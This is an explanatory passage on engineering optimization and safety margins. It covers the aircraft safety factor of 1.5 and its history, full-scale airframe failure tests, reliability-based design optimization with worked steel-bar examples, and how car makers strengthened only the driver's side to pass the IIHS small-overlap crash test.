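Optimizing an airfoil over a densely sampled range of operating conditions still takes a lot of computation. *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology* (2026) lists the computing effort of earlier robust studies, including one by Tao and Sun (2019) that needed 4,250 detailed flow calculations for only 12 design variables, even though a learned model did part of the work.

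A model trained beforehand on many airfoils can estimate drag without a new flow calculation for each condition. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) applies such a model to a standard multi-point problem and notes that the computation needed for prediction does not depend on the number of design points. This could make Drela's rule practical to follow. But a learned model has errors, and an optimizer can select a shape only because the model underestimates its drag, much as the one-node hinges resulted from an error in the finite-element analysis. The method therefore also estimates the model's uncertainty during the optimization.

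## Aircraft wings and the required safety factor of 1.5

Aircraft makers optimize the structure of a wing for weight, so it tends to end up at its limits, like the other designs described so far. Yet airliners very rarely break up in flight, partly because a rule requires the structure to carry 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. An optimizer can remove only the strength beyond that requirement.

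### Limit load, ultimate load and margin of safety

Limit load is the highest load the designer expects the aircraft to meet. *Structural Reliability*, a chapter of the US military handbook on composite materials, MIL-HDBK-17-3F, explains that designers derive this load from the extremes of speed, weight, weather and pilot input, and that some aircraft are very unlikely ever to reach it. Ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by the safety factor, which is normally 1.5.

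For large aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010) requires the structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. Between the two loads, a wing may bend permanently as long as it doesn't fail. The three-second requirement doesn't apply to dynamic tests that simulate the actual load conditions. European rules set the same factor and the same three seconds, according to *Ultimate Load*, an entry in SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference. The US factor was still 1.5 in a February 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety*.

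Engineers express what is left over as the margin of safety:

margin of safety = (load at which the part fails ÷ ultimate load) − 1

If the limit load on a part is 100 kN, its ultimate load is 150 kN. A part that fails at 165 kN has a margin of safety of 0.10. A part that fails at exactly 150 kN has a margin of zero and only just meets the rule.

Applied to the steel bar from the opening example, with 100 kN now as the limit load, the rule changes the stress constraint to

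1.5F/A − 250 ≤ 0

The lightest permitted bar now has a cross-sectional area of 600 square millimetres instead of 400 and weighs 4.71 kg per metre instead of 3.14. The optimizer still stops where the margin of safety is zero, but this bar can carry 50% more than the limit load.

An optimizer can therefore still use everything the rules permit, but the safety factor makes those rules strict enough that a design with no margin against them has a large margin against real loads. The extra 50% stays because it is part of a constraint, unlike the rust allowance on the same bar, which disappeared.

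The metal determines which of the two requirements limits the design. The early aircraft alloy 17ST failed at 55,000 psi but deformed permanently from about 32,000 psi. If stress is proportional to load, a 17ST part that just reaches 55,000 psi at ultimate load reaches 36,700 psi at limit load and deforms permanently, so the limit-load requirement governs its size. Thin parts in X-4130 steel failed at 95,000 psi and deformed permanently from 75,000 psi. A part that just reaches 95,000 psi at ultimate load reaches only 63,300 psi at limit load, so the ultimate-load requirement governs its size and the part meets the limit-load requirement with margin.

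### Three airframes tested to failure

*Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that a manufacturer must back up its strength calculations with tests unless it has shown that analysis alone is reliable. Manufacturers sometimes keep loading a full-size airframe until it breaks, which shows its actual margin of safety.

In January 1995, Boeing broke the wings of a 777 at about 154% of limit load, about 3% above the required ultimate load of 150%. The wing of an Airbus A380 broke in February 2006 at between 145% and 150% of limit load, up to about 3% below ultimate load. In September 2019, the fuselage of a Boeing 777X tore open just short of ultimate load.

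Airbus reinforced the A380's wing, and the European and US regulators certified the aircraft that December. After the 777X test, Boeing said it did not expect a significant effect on the design.

All three structures failed within about 3% of the required load, either above or below it. Three tests are too few to show how often airframes fall short, but the results fit designs that aim for a margin of safety near zero, where a small calculation error can put the real structure above or below the requirement. The shortfalls did not mean the structures would have failed in ordinary service. Even at the low end of the range for its failure load, the A380's wing carried 45% more than limit load.

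### How the Air Corps arrived at 1.5

Early safety factors were much larger. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a US Air Force history, quotes a 1900 letter in which Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. In the 1920s, engineers commonly assumed a factor of 2.0, but their requirements specified only ultimate loads, and no rule limited pilots to half of those loads.

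Flight tests showed how small the margin between flight loads and design loads could be. In 1924, the Army pilot James Doolittle pulled up sharply in an aircraft designed for 8.5 g, or 8.5 times its weight. He reached 7.8 g, so the design load was only 1.09 times the load in flight. In a later series of tests, a fighter designed for 12 g reached 9 g, a ratio of 1.33.

The same later tests measured loads on the tail at about two thirds of the design values. One report assumed a factor of 2.0 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another cited the same measurements in support of a factor of 1.5. Muller and Schmid comment that the data could not establish either value statistically. Opinion had changed, however, because aircraft were flying at two thirds or more of their ultimate load without damage.

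The US Army Air Corps introduced a factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a formal requirement for the whole aircraft in March 1934. Muller and Schmid show that the tail rule came before the new aluminium alloy 24ST, which supported the choice of 1.5 but did not cause it. Many engineers later believed the number came from the alloy, because its breaking strength was about 1.5 times the stress at which it deformed permanently.

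The limit load was also a compromise. Designing for the highest recorded accelerations would have raised the ultimate load to 15.75 g. The Air Corps rejected this because it would have added weight and reduced performance. Instead, it kept the load factors already in use and set limits on how pilots could fly. The rule therefore protects an aircraft only if its pilots mostly stay within those limits.

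### The right quantity and an honest load

The rule applies the factor to the external load, which is not the same as applying it to the stress or the deflection. Suppose a slightly bent column has a buckling load 1.6 times the limit load. By the simple formula used earlier for imperfect shells, its extra deflection at limit load is 1/(1.6 − 1), or about 1.7 times the initial bend. At ultimate load it is 1/(1.6/1.5 − 1), or 15 times the initial bend. Raising the load by half therefore multiplies the extra deflection by nine. An engineer who calculated the deflection at limit load and multiplied it by 1.5 would miss most of the increase.

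The factor also gives little assurance about damage that builds up over many flights. TU Delft's lecture slides *Design & certification approach* describe two fatal accidents in 1954 involving the Comet, an early jet airliner. Both fuselages burst at cruising altitude, after 1,286 and 903 flights, from cracks that had started at window openings. Pressurizing the cabin on each flight had made the cracks grow, a process called fatigue. Yet a full-size test airframe had lasted about 16,000 simulated flights.

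TU Delft's *Design philosophies* (2018) explains that the test airframe lasted longer than the aircraft in service because engineers had overloaded it to prove its strength before the fatigue test began. A single high load can permanently stretch the metal around an opening. When the load comes off, the surrounding metal squeezes the stretched part, which slows the growth of cracks.

Optimizing for strength can make fatigue failure more likely. The TU Delft slides list smaller margins, made possible by more accurate calculation, and stronger alloys with poor resistance to fatigue. Both allow a lighter structure to meet a requirement for a single large load, but they reduce protection against repeated small loads unless the designer adds a separate requirement for it.

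Even when the factor is applied to the right quantity, the protection it gives depends on how accurately that quantity was estimated. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a NASA paper by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, gives a simple model that can illustrate this. The model assumes that loads are normally distributed and that every structure fails at exactly its ultimate load, with a margin of safety of zero. If the limit load is three standard deviations from the mean, a factor of 1.5 puts failure at 4.5 standard deviations, and the probability that a load exceeds the strength is about 3.4 in a million.

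Now suppose that all the loads are really 20% higher than the designer estimated. The same structure fails at 4.5/1.2, or 3.75, standard deviations, and the probability of failure rises 26-fold, to about 88 in a million. On paper the margin of safety is still zero, and the structure would pass its ultimate-load test, because the test uses the same low estimate.

Real loads sometimes exceed the limit. Zipay and colleagues list a Boeing 707 that broke up near Mount Fuji in 1966 in a gust well above its design limit. They also describe a Boeing 727 that rolled into a dive over Michigan in 1979 and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, exceeding the airframe's speed limit. The plane lost a slat from one wing and was substantially damaged, but it landed and all 89 people on board survived.

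### The factor together with other safeguards

Safety factors are only one of an aircraft's protections, and they may not be the largest. In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka modelled the failure of a representative piece of aircraft structure. With the factor of 1.5 alone, they calculated a probability of failure between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. This is far higher than in the NASA model because they did not assume that the strength is known exactly, and included errors in the calculations as well as scatter in materials, loads and dimensions.

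Acar and colleagues then added conservative material values and certification tests, the strength tests a manufacturer carries out for the regulator. With these two safeguards and the safety factor of 1.5, the calculated probability of failure fell to about one in ten million. They suggest that conservative load estimates and structural redundancy, which lets other parts take over when one fails, may explain why real airliners have an even better record.

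To guard against weak batches of material, designers assume a strength well below the average. They often use the B-basis value, a strength that engineers are 95% confident at least 90% of the material will exceed. Engineers find this value by testing many small samples. In a later model, described in *Effects of Structural Tests on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Haftka and Kim normally assume 50 such samples, followed by tests of three larger structural elements and a certification test of the whole structure.

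Acar and colleagues distinguish errors, which affect every aircraft of the same type, from variability, the differences between individual aircraft. A certification test guards mainly against errors. If the engineers have overestimated the strength of a joint, the test airframe has the same weak joint as the rest of the fleet, and a single test can expose it. But that test reveals little about variability, because the next airframe might be weaker. In their model, tests help most when the safety factor is low and errors make up most of the uncertainty.

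In his doctoral dissertation, Acar found that certification tests improve safety more than a larger safety factor does, and that even a small reduction in errors improves it more than the tests do. In the later model, a manufacturer can also do more tests and build a lighter structure that has the same probability of failure and still satisfies the rule. These probabilities are best used for comparison, because the later model assumes, for example, that every aircraft experiences its limit load, which makes failure look much more likely than it is.

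The rule fixes the size of only one of these safeguards, so optimization can reduce the others. To save weight while keeping the factor of 1.5, Zipay and colleagues recommend tightening manufacturing tolerances, reviewing the loads for unnecessary conservatism, selecting material by its measured strength and using optimization programs. Replacing a cautious guess with better knowledge loses little safety. But each of these savings also removes strength that the factor does not include, so an aircraft with a margin of safety of zero is weaker with all of these savings than without them.

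### The dispute over a single factor

The argument against a universal factor of 1.5 is that it ignores how much engineers know about a particular structure. MIL-HDBK-17-3F warns that the factor may be too large in some cases and too small in others, and that past success does not guarantee it will be enough in future. The handbook's main criticism is that conservative assumptions compound. A composite part may have to carry the worst load, multiplied by 1.5, at the worst temperature and moisture, with the worst undetected damage and a conservative material strength. These conditions are unlikely to occur together, so the part is heavier than it needs to be.

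The opposite danger comes from scatter in material strength. Suppose two materials have the same B-basis strength of 100 units, based on many tests. One has an average strength of about 104 units with a standard deviation of 3, while the other has an average of about 113 with a standard deviation of 10. If strengths are normally distributed, practically none of the first material is weaker than 80 units, but about one piece in 1,900 of the second is. The rule nevertheless requires the same safety factor for both. MIL-HDBK-17-3F makes the same point about metals and composites, and proposes designing for a target probability of failure instead.

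Defenders of the factor reply that it covers errors nobody can list. In 1939, the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps engineering centre, considered lowering it because newer aluminium alloys kept their shape until much closer to their breaking strength. He dropped the idea when colleagues explained that the factor covered many design uncertainties, including fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and metal of the wrong thickness. They added that it might help an aircraft hit by shellfire.

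Zipay and colleagues also defend the factor, but for a much narrower purpose. They say it covers loads above the limit, the extra deflection these loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. They exclude mistakes in the analysis, poor design, scatter in material strength and faulty manufacture, and they regard it as luck if the extra strength saves a structure with a misdrilled hole.

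Extra metal adds strength whatever its official purpose, so the 1939 list is right about what the factor can help with. The narrower account is the better guide for a designer, because errors use up the same reserve. If a part is 5% weaker than planned because it is too thin, and another 10% weaker because the analysis was wrong, the real factor is 1.5 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 1.28. An engineer who relies on the factor to cover a careless analysis therefore leaves less reserve strength for gusts.

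Lowering the safety factor would save a moderate amount of weight. Using a formula fitted to aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, Zipay and colleagues estimate that reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4% of the structural weight, and reducing it to 1.25 would save about 10%. In their simple model, with the limit load at three standard deviations, failure is about four times as likely at 1.4 as at 1.5, and about 26 times as likely at 1.25.

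Spacecraft already use a safety factor of 1.4. It comes from a study of boosters for the X-20, a planned US Air Force spaceplane. The study used it with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA's programmes kept the 1.4 but generally omitted the second factor. To make up for the lower safety factor, engineers reduced the chance of exceeding limit load, for example by updating a rocket's steering program on launch day to suit the winds.

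Some designers use a factor higher than 1.5 where they know less. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, a guide for people who build light aircraft, mentions a factor of 2.0 for composites. Spacecraft engineers have also used a factor of 2.0 to justify not testing a structure at all. Zipay and colleagues reject this practice because a higher factor can't make up for misunderstanding how the load travels through the structure.

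## Structures sized to a target probability of failure

The aircraft rule fixes a safety factor, and the probability of failure follows from it. Engineers can instead choose the highest probability of failure they will accept and have a computer find the cheapest structure that meets it. The margin is then smaller for structures with more predictable loads and more uniform material. But the optimizer removes any strength beyond what the target requires, so the margin is right only if engineers know how often very high loads and very weak material occur.

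### The steel bar with a margin

Suppose the load on the steel bar from the opening example has a standard deviation of 10% of its 100 kN average, and the bar's strength has a standard deviation of 5% of its 250 MPa average. Both are normally distributed and independent. Let n be the bar's average capacity divided by the average load, so n = 1 for the bar with no margin. n differs from the aircraft safety factor, which multiplies the highest expected load instead of the average.

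The capacity minus the load averages 100(n − 1) kN. The variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is 100√((0.05n)² + 0.1²) kN. The reliability index β is the average margin measured in these standard deviations:

β = (n − 1)/√((0.05n)² + 0.1²)

The bar fails when the margin is negative, which has probability Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

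| n | Area | Mass per metre | Reliability index | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 400 mm² | 3.14 kg | 0 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 480 mm² | 3.77 kg | 1.7 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 600 mm² | 4.71 kg | 4.0 | 3 in 100,000 |

Half as much steel again therefore reduces the failures from one bar in two to about one in 32,000. Solving the formula for n gives the ratio needed for a chosen index:

n = [1 + β√(V_R² + V_F² − β²V_R²V_F²)]/(1 − β²V_R²)

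Here V_R is the scatter of the strength (0.05) and V_F is the scatter of the load (0.1). By this formula, adding 5% more steel raises the bar's reliability index from 4.0 to 4.5 and makes failure about ten times less likely. *Links between the factor-of-safety and the reliability methods of design* (Latcha and Der Hovanesian, 1992) relates safety factors to reliability so that engineers can use data on scatter in ordinary deterministic calculations.

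Reliability-based design optimization puts the target into the problem as a constraint:

minimize cost(d) subject to P[G_j(X) < 0] ≤ p_j, for j = 1, …, m

The design variables d are often the average values of dimensions, and X lists the random quantities. Each function G_j is negative when the structure fails in the jth way, and p_j is the highest probability allowed for that failure. For the bar, G is the capacity minus the load. Because steel costs money, the optimizer uses only enough to meet the limit on the probability of failure. If that limit is 3.2 in 100,000, the optimum is n = 1.5. The bar then has a margin over the average load, but its probability of failure is the highest allowed.

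### The first-order reliability method

Most structures have no simple formula for the probability of failure. A computer can estimate it by simulating randomly varied copies of the structure, but rare failures take many copies to find. *A New Study on Reliability-Based Design Optimization* (Tu, Choi and Park, 1999) gives the usual minimum sample size as 10 divided by the failure probability, which is about 316,000 copies for the bar at n = 1.5. The optimizer needs a new estimate for every design it tries.

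The first-order reliability method replaces the simulation with a search for the likeliest way to fail. It first converts each random quantity into a standard normal variable, which has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. For the bar, let u_R and u_F be the number of standard deviations by which the strength and the load exceed their averages. At n = 1.5, the margin in kilonewtons is

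G = 50 + 7.5u_R − 10u_F

The average case is at the origin, where both variables are zero, and other combinations become less likely the further they are from it. The most likely failure is therefore the point on the line G = 0 nearest to the origin. This point is at u_R = −2.4 and u_F = 3.2, which corresponds to steel of 220 MPa under a load of 132 kN. Its distance from the origin is √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4, the same index as before.

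The answer is exact for the bar because G = 0 is a straight line. In most structures the boundary between safety and failure is curved. The method replaces it with the straight line (or flat surface) that touches it at the nearest point, so the probability is approximate.

Tu and colleagues compare two ways of using this search in an optimization. In the reliability index approach, the computer finds the nearest failure and checks that its distance is at least the target index. In the performance measure approach, the computer finds the smallest margin among points whose distance equals the target index and checks that this margin is not negative. With a target index of 3.8, the bar passes both checks, because its nearest failure is 4.0 away and its smallest margin at a distance of 3.8 is 2.5 kN.

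They test both approaches on a problem with two random quantities, each spread evenly over a range of 1 on either side of its average. The designer chooses the averages d₁ and d₂:

minimize d₁ + d₂ subject to P[X₁ + 2X₂ < 10] ≤ 2% and P[2X₁ + X₂ < 10] ≤ 3%

The problem is small enough to calculate the exact probabilities as well.

| Method | d₁, d₂ | Cost | Chance of breaking the first limit | Chance of breaking the second |
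|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter ignored | 3.333, 3.333 | 6.667 | 50% | 50% |
| First-order method | 4.123, 4.230 | 8.353 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Exact probabilities | 4.060, 4.187 | 8.247 | 2% | 3% |

The first-order design costs 25% more than the deterministic optimum. It is also slightly safer than the targets require, because the first-order approximation overestimates the probability of failure in this problem, though it can underestimate that probability in others.

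Both approaches reached the same design. The performance measure approach needed one round and two searches for likely failures, while the reliability index approach needed five rounds and ten searches. From a different starting point, the index approach failed because its first step led to a design that could not fail within the assumed ranges. That design had no nearest failure, and therefore no finite index.

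### From a target index to a building code

Few engineers calculate a failure probability for each beam. Building code writers choose a target reliability index and convert it into partial factors, some of which multiply the load while others divide the strength. The European standard EN 1990 recommends an index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

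The conversion starts from the likeliest failure. In the bar at n = 1.5, the load at that point is 3.2 standard deviations above average, or 0.8 of the index, and the strength is 2.4 below average, or 0.6 of the index. These shares differ from one structure to another. So that one set of factors can serve many structures, the Eurocode method fixes them at 0.7 for loads and 0.8 for strength. If the load on the bar is the highest in 50 years, the values to design for are:

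design load = 100 × (1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.10) = 126.6 kN

design strength = 250 × (1 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 0.05) = 212 MPa

Codes express these as multiples of characteristic values that an engineer can look up. The characteristic strength is usually the value that 95% of the material exceeds, which is 229 MPa here. If the characteristic load is the average load, the partial factors are 1.27 for the load and 1.08 for the strength. The lightest bar that satisfies these factors has a cross-sectional area of 597 square millimetres, compared with 589 for a bar with a reliability index of exactly 3.8.

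The Eurocodes recommend higher load factors, 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, which also allow for errors in the load model. Loads that scatter more need larger factors. If the load on the bar scattered by 20% and the engineer still used a factor of 1.27, the failure probability would be about 1%.

### Dependence on the tails

The failure probability of an optimized structure depends on the tails of the assumed distributions, where loads are very high or strengths are very low. The table shows what happens to the bar at n = 1.5 if one assumption is wrong.

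| True situation | Failures per 100,000 | n needed to restore the target |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3 | 1.50 |
| Average load 5% higher | 16 | 1.56 |
| Load follows a Gumbel distribution | 146 | 1.82 |
| Strength scatters by 10% | 277 | 1.84 |

If the strength scatters by 10% instead of 5%, the index drops from 4.0 to about 2.8, and the bar fails nearly 90 times as often. The Gumbel distribution, a common model for extreme winds, has a heavier upper tail than the normal distribution. In the table, a Gumbel load with the same average and standard deviation as the assumed load makes failures 46 times as common.

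A small number of measurements would not show which distribution is right. Under either distribution, an engineer would expect about three of 20 measured loads to exceed 110 kN and fewer than one to exceed 120 kN. But failure is most likely to occur at 132 kN, where the engineer would probably have no data.

*Reliability-based design optimization using probabilistic sufficiency factor* (Qu and Haftka, 2004) studies a beam whose probability of failure also falls steeply as its cross-section grows. The beam sticks out from a wall and carries random sideways and vertical loads at its free end. Sized for strength using average values, it needs a cross-section of 7.66 square inches and has a 50% probability of failure. By the paper's formulas, limiting that probability to 0.135% takes about 9.52 square inches, or 24% more.

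When Qu and Haftka added a limit on the beam's tip deflection, an approximation error left their optimum with a failure probability of 0.314%, more than twice the target of 0.135%. A designer can't tell from that probability how much material to add, so they calculated the safety factor that the beam had a 0.135% chance of falling below. It was 0.973 instead of the required 1. Stress and deflection fall faster than the area grows, so adding 1.8% more area was enough to lower the probability of failure to 0.130%.

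Elishakoff and Santoro write that several studies have shown the probability of failure to be extremely sensitive to errors in the model, the data and the numerical calculation. Sorensen and Enevoldsen (1993), in *Sensitivity weaknesses in application of some statistical distributions in 1st-order reliability methods*, found examples in which the first-order reliability index rose when a random quantity became more scattered around the same average. A program that chooses manufacturing tolerances could then wrongly treat looser tolerances as safer.

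### Measuring reliability without probabilities

Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, has proposed assessing reliability without probabilities. *A Non-Probabilistic Concept of Reliability* (Ben-Haim, 1994) includes an example of how the failure probability depends on the assumed load distribution. He instead asks how wrong the models and data can be before a design stops meeting its requirements. Technion's *Mechanical Reliability* explains that a design that works over a large range of error is preferable to one that works only if the data are nearly correct.

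For the bar, suppose that the load may be too high and the strength too low by the same fraction h. The bar just survives when n(1 − h) = 1 + h, so

h = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

The bar tolerates no error at n = 1, an error of 9% at n = 1.2 and one of 20% at n = 1.5. For the robust trusses, the engineer chose the size of the uncertainty set beforehand, but here the size is the result of the calculation. This method doesn't require a probability distribution, but someone still has to judge whether errors of 20% are likely.

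Crespo, Kenny and Giesy combine the two ideas in *Robust Design Optimization via Failure Domain Bounding*. They enlarge a box around the nominal values until it touches a failure, then calculate the probability of falling outside it. The true failure probability can't be higher than this, because everything inside the box is safe. For the bar at n = 1.5, a box of plus or minus 20% gives an upper bound of 4.6%. If the strength scatter is really 10%, the bound roughly doubles, to 8.9%. The bound is much less sensitive to the assumed scatter than the calculated probability of failure is, but it is also more than a thousand times larger. Crespo and colleagues suggest changing the shape of the box to tighten the bound.

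### Allowing for a doubtful distribution

Engineers can keep the probability target and add a margin for their uncertainty about the distribution. If ten tests of the steel show a scatter of 5%, and strength is normally distributed, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true scatter is below 8.2%. Designing for 8.2% requires n = 1.68, or 12% more steel than designing for 5%. If 50 tests show the same 5% scatter, the upper limit falls to 6.0%, and the bar needs 3% more steel than the design for 5%.

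In *Reliability-based design optimization under sampling uncertainty*, Bae, Kim and Jang (2018) let the optimizer make a similar trade to account for simulation error. In their example, the true failure probability is 1% and the target is 1.3%. With 1,000 simulated samples, a cautious estimate of that probability is 1.52%, so the design fails the check. The optimizer can make the design slightly safer or add 1,970 samples. Adding samples does not help if they are drawn from the wrong distribution.

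Bayesian methods treat the distribution as uncertain. Fujiyama and Kanno (2025), in *Second-order cone programming for distributionally robust compliance optimization of trusses*, describe one such method, by Moon and colleagues, which uses two nested simulations. The outer one generates distributions that fit the data, and the inner one calculates the failure probability under each. The design must meet its target with a chosen level of confidence. Fujiyama and Kanno object that this requires heavy computing and still assumes a type of distribution, which may be wrong.

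The distributionally robust approach from topology optimization, which covers a set of distributions, can also limit the probability of failure. In *Structural Reliability under Uncertainty in Moments* (Kanno, 2021), the set contains all distributions, of any shape, whose averages, variances and correlations lie within given bounds. Kanno proved that the limit on failure probability then reduces to deterministic constraints.

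Such a guarantee can require much more steel. If engineers know only the average and standard deviation of the margin, the highest possible failure probability is 1/(1 + β²), which is 5.9% for the bar at n = 1.5. Adding steel increases the bar's scatter in strength along with its average strength, so β can never exceed 20, and no amount of steel can guarantee a failure probability below about 1 in 400. The worst distributions include ones in which a few bars have almost no strength.

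A smaller set avoids such extremes but depends more on the data. Fujiyama and Kanno replace each measured force on a truss with a narrow hump of probability and let the weights of the humps vary within a limit. Their method doesn't assume a type of distribution, but it gives almost no probability to loads far outside the measured range.

They also limit the conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst chosen fraction of cases. A probability constraint counts a slightly overloaded bar and one overloaded by 50% equally as failures, so making failures milder does not help satisfy it. The bar needs n = 1.53, or 2% more steel, for the average margin in the worst 3.2 cases in 100,000 to be at least zero.

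Calculating such an average requires accurate results in the tail, where simplified models may be least reliable. *Risk-averse design optimization with CVaR constraints via multifidelity tail-region correction* (2026) describes a method that runs a fast approximate model on all the samples and uses the model's estimated error to find those that might belong to the tail. It then runs the detailed model only on samples chosen from this group. This corrects errors in the structural calculation, but the samples still come from an assumed distribution.

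*A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov, 2025) describes a program that works directly with measured or simulated conditions instead of fitting a distribution to them. The program shifts each condition slightly to allow for measurement error and searches for a design that survives nearly all of them. Crespo and colleagues tested it on an aircraft wing that had to be light and avoid flutter, a form of unstable vibration. A wing designed from only 50 conditions did not fail in any of 10,000 simulated ones. This supports a failure probability below about 3 in 10,000, a limit ten times the bar's target.

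To save weight, an engineer can allow a wing to fail in a few conditions, which the optimizer selects. In one version of the method, the selection does not account for how badly the wing fails. The optimizer tends to select the most demanding conditions, because not having to design for them saves the most weight. It uses up the permitted failures as it does any other slack.

### Mistakes outside the calculation

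All these methods account for variation in loads, materials and calculations, but not for mistakes such as a missing bolt or a misread drawing, which cause many of the worst failures. A 1976 study by Matousek and Schneider traced most of about 800 cases of structural damage to human error. In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people, after a change to the hanger rods doubled the load on some of the connections. EN 1990 notes that the reliability index does not necessarily indicate the actual frequency of failure, which depends heavily on human error.

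Even rare mistakes can cause more failures than the calculated probability accounts for. Suppose that one bar in 1,000 has half its intended strength because of a blunder. At n = 1.5 nearly all of these bars fail, which raises the total from 3 failures per 100,000 bars to about 102. The extra 5% of steel that makes the calculated probability of failure ten times smaller reduces this total only to 98. An inspection that catches nine blunders in ten reduces the total from 102 to 13.

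## Cars designed to pass a known test

Most of the designs described so far came from computer programs working against limits that engineers had set. Teams of engineers can produce similar results when an outside body publishes a test and buyers or governments act on the scores. The engineers then have a strong reason to improve what the test measures and less reason to improve anything else. This happened with crash tests in the United States and fuel tests in Europe.

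### Crashing 40% of the front

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US car insurers, began rating cars by crash test in 1995. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* describes the original moderate-overlap test. A car hits a barrier with a crushable aluminium face at 40 mph, with the barrier overlapping 40% of the car's width on the driver's side. The forces are similar to those in a collision between two cars of equal weight, each travelling at just under 40 mph. IIHS uses a dummy in the driver's seat to estimate the likely injuries, and rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

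The US government already ran full-width frontal tests, which stress seat belts and airbags more, while an offset crash stresses the car's structure more (IIHS, 2025). Manufacturers responded with stronger passenger compartments and with crush zones, parts of the front that fold up and absorb energy. According to Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*, fewer than 20% of the cars tested in 1995 earned a good rating, and by 2012 virtually all did.

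IIHS can't order a manufacturer to change a car, so its ratings influence manufacturers mainly through sales. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, asked US dealers what happened after the Volvo S60 did well in a new test. Sales of the S60 were 41% higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before. But the week before was slow, and sales afterwards were only 16% higher than three weeks earlier. The survey suggests that the result influenced buyers, but doesn't show how much or for how long.

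### Crashing 25% of the front

People still died in frontal crashes in cars with good ratings. Cicchino cites a study of such cars in which small-overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in the front seats. In a small-overlap crash, only a corner of the car hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole.

In 2012 IIHS added a test for small overlap frontal crashes. The speed is 40 mph, as in its earlier frontal test, but the barrier is rigid and only 25% of the car's width strikes it. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)* (2012) sets the speed to within 0.6 mph and the overlap to within one percentage point, so a manufacturer can closely repeat the test in its own laboratory.

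A car that did well at 40% overlap could fail at 25% because the barrier misses most of the structure that engineers had strengthened. The crush zones lie further in, so the force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet. The driver moves sideways as well as forwards and can slide off the front airbag.

The first group consisted of 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (Claims Journal, 2012). The poor ones were the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models, so a high price did not guarantee protection in this kind of crash. Adrian Lund, then the institute's president, said in Automotive Fleet that most manufacturers designed their cars to "ace" the existing frontal tests. Volvo, whose S60 had the structure that held up best, had run its own similar small-overlap tests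 since the late 1980s.

Manufacturers then strengthened the passenger compartment, and some extended the bumper or added parts that would catch the barrier. Many lengthened the side curtain airbags. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards.

### The side that nobody tested

IIHS ran its small-overlap test only on the driver's side, because a car always has a driver but often has no passenger. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) reports the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings these SUVs would have received for the passenger's side.

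| SUV | Did the front structure look the same on both sides? | Passenger-side rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes parts of the car into the passenger compartment. In the RAV4, maximum intrusion was 13 inches greater on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. In the Rogue, it was 10 inches greater. The Forester and CX-5 also did substantially worse on the passenger's side, although their structures looked symmetrical. Their manufacturers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side only, a difference that an inspector can't see.

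Some of the differences had causes other than designing for the test. The mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car. IIHS considered the differences in the Tucson and CR-V small enough to be normal variation between tests. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, and the car lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags. The other four of the seven cars had clearly weaker structures on the passenger's side.

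A second comparison points more directly to the test as the cause. The institute also ran the moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, explained that manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide. Countries that drive on the left run the moderate-overlap test on the other side of the car, but only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. The RAV4 was therefore strong on both sides in the moderate-overlap crash, which was tested on both sides, but only on the driver's side in the small-overlap crash, which was tested only there. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the pedals don't easily explain the RAV4's results.

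The driver-side rating had become an active constraint, as defined in the opening section. No constraint covered strength on the passenger's side, so adding it increased weight and cost without improving the rating. Similarly, the airfoils had low drag only at the speeds in the objective. But the engineers were not hiding anything. Toyota said it had improved the driver's side at once rather than wait until it could re-engineer both, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to do this if it let them fix more models quickly.

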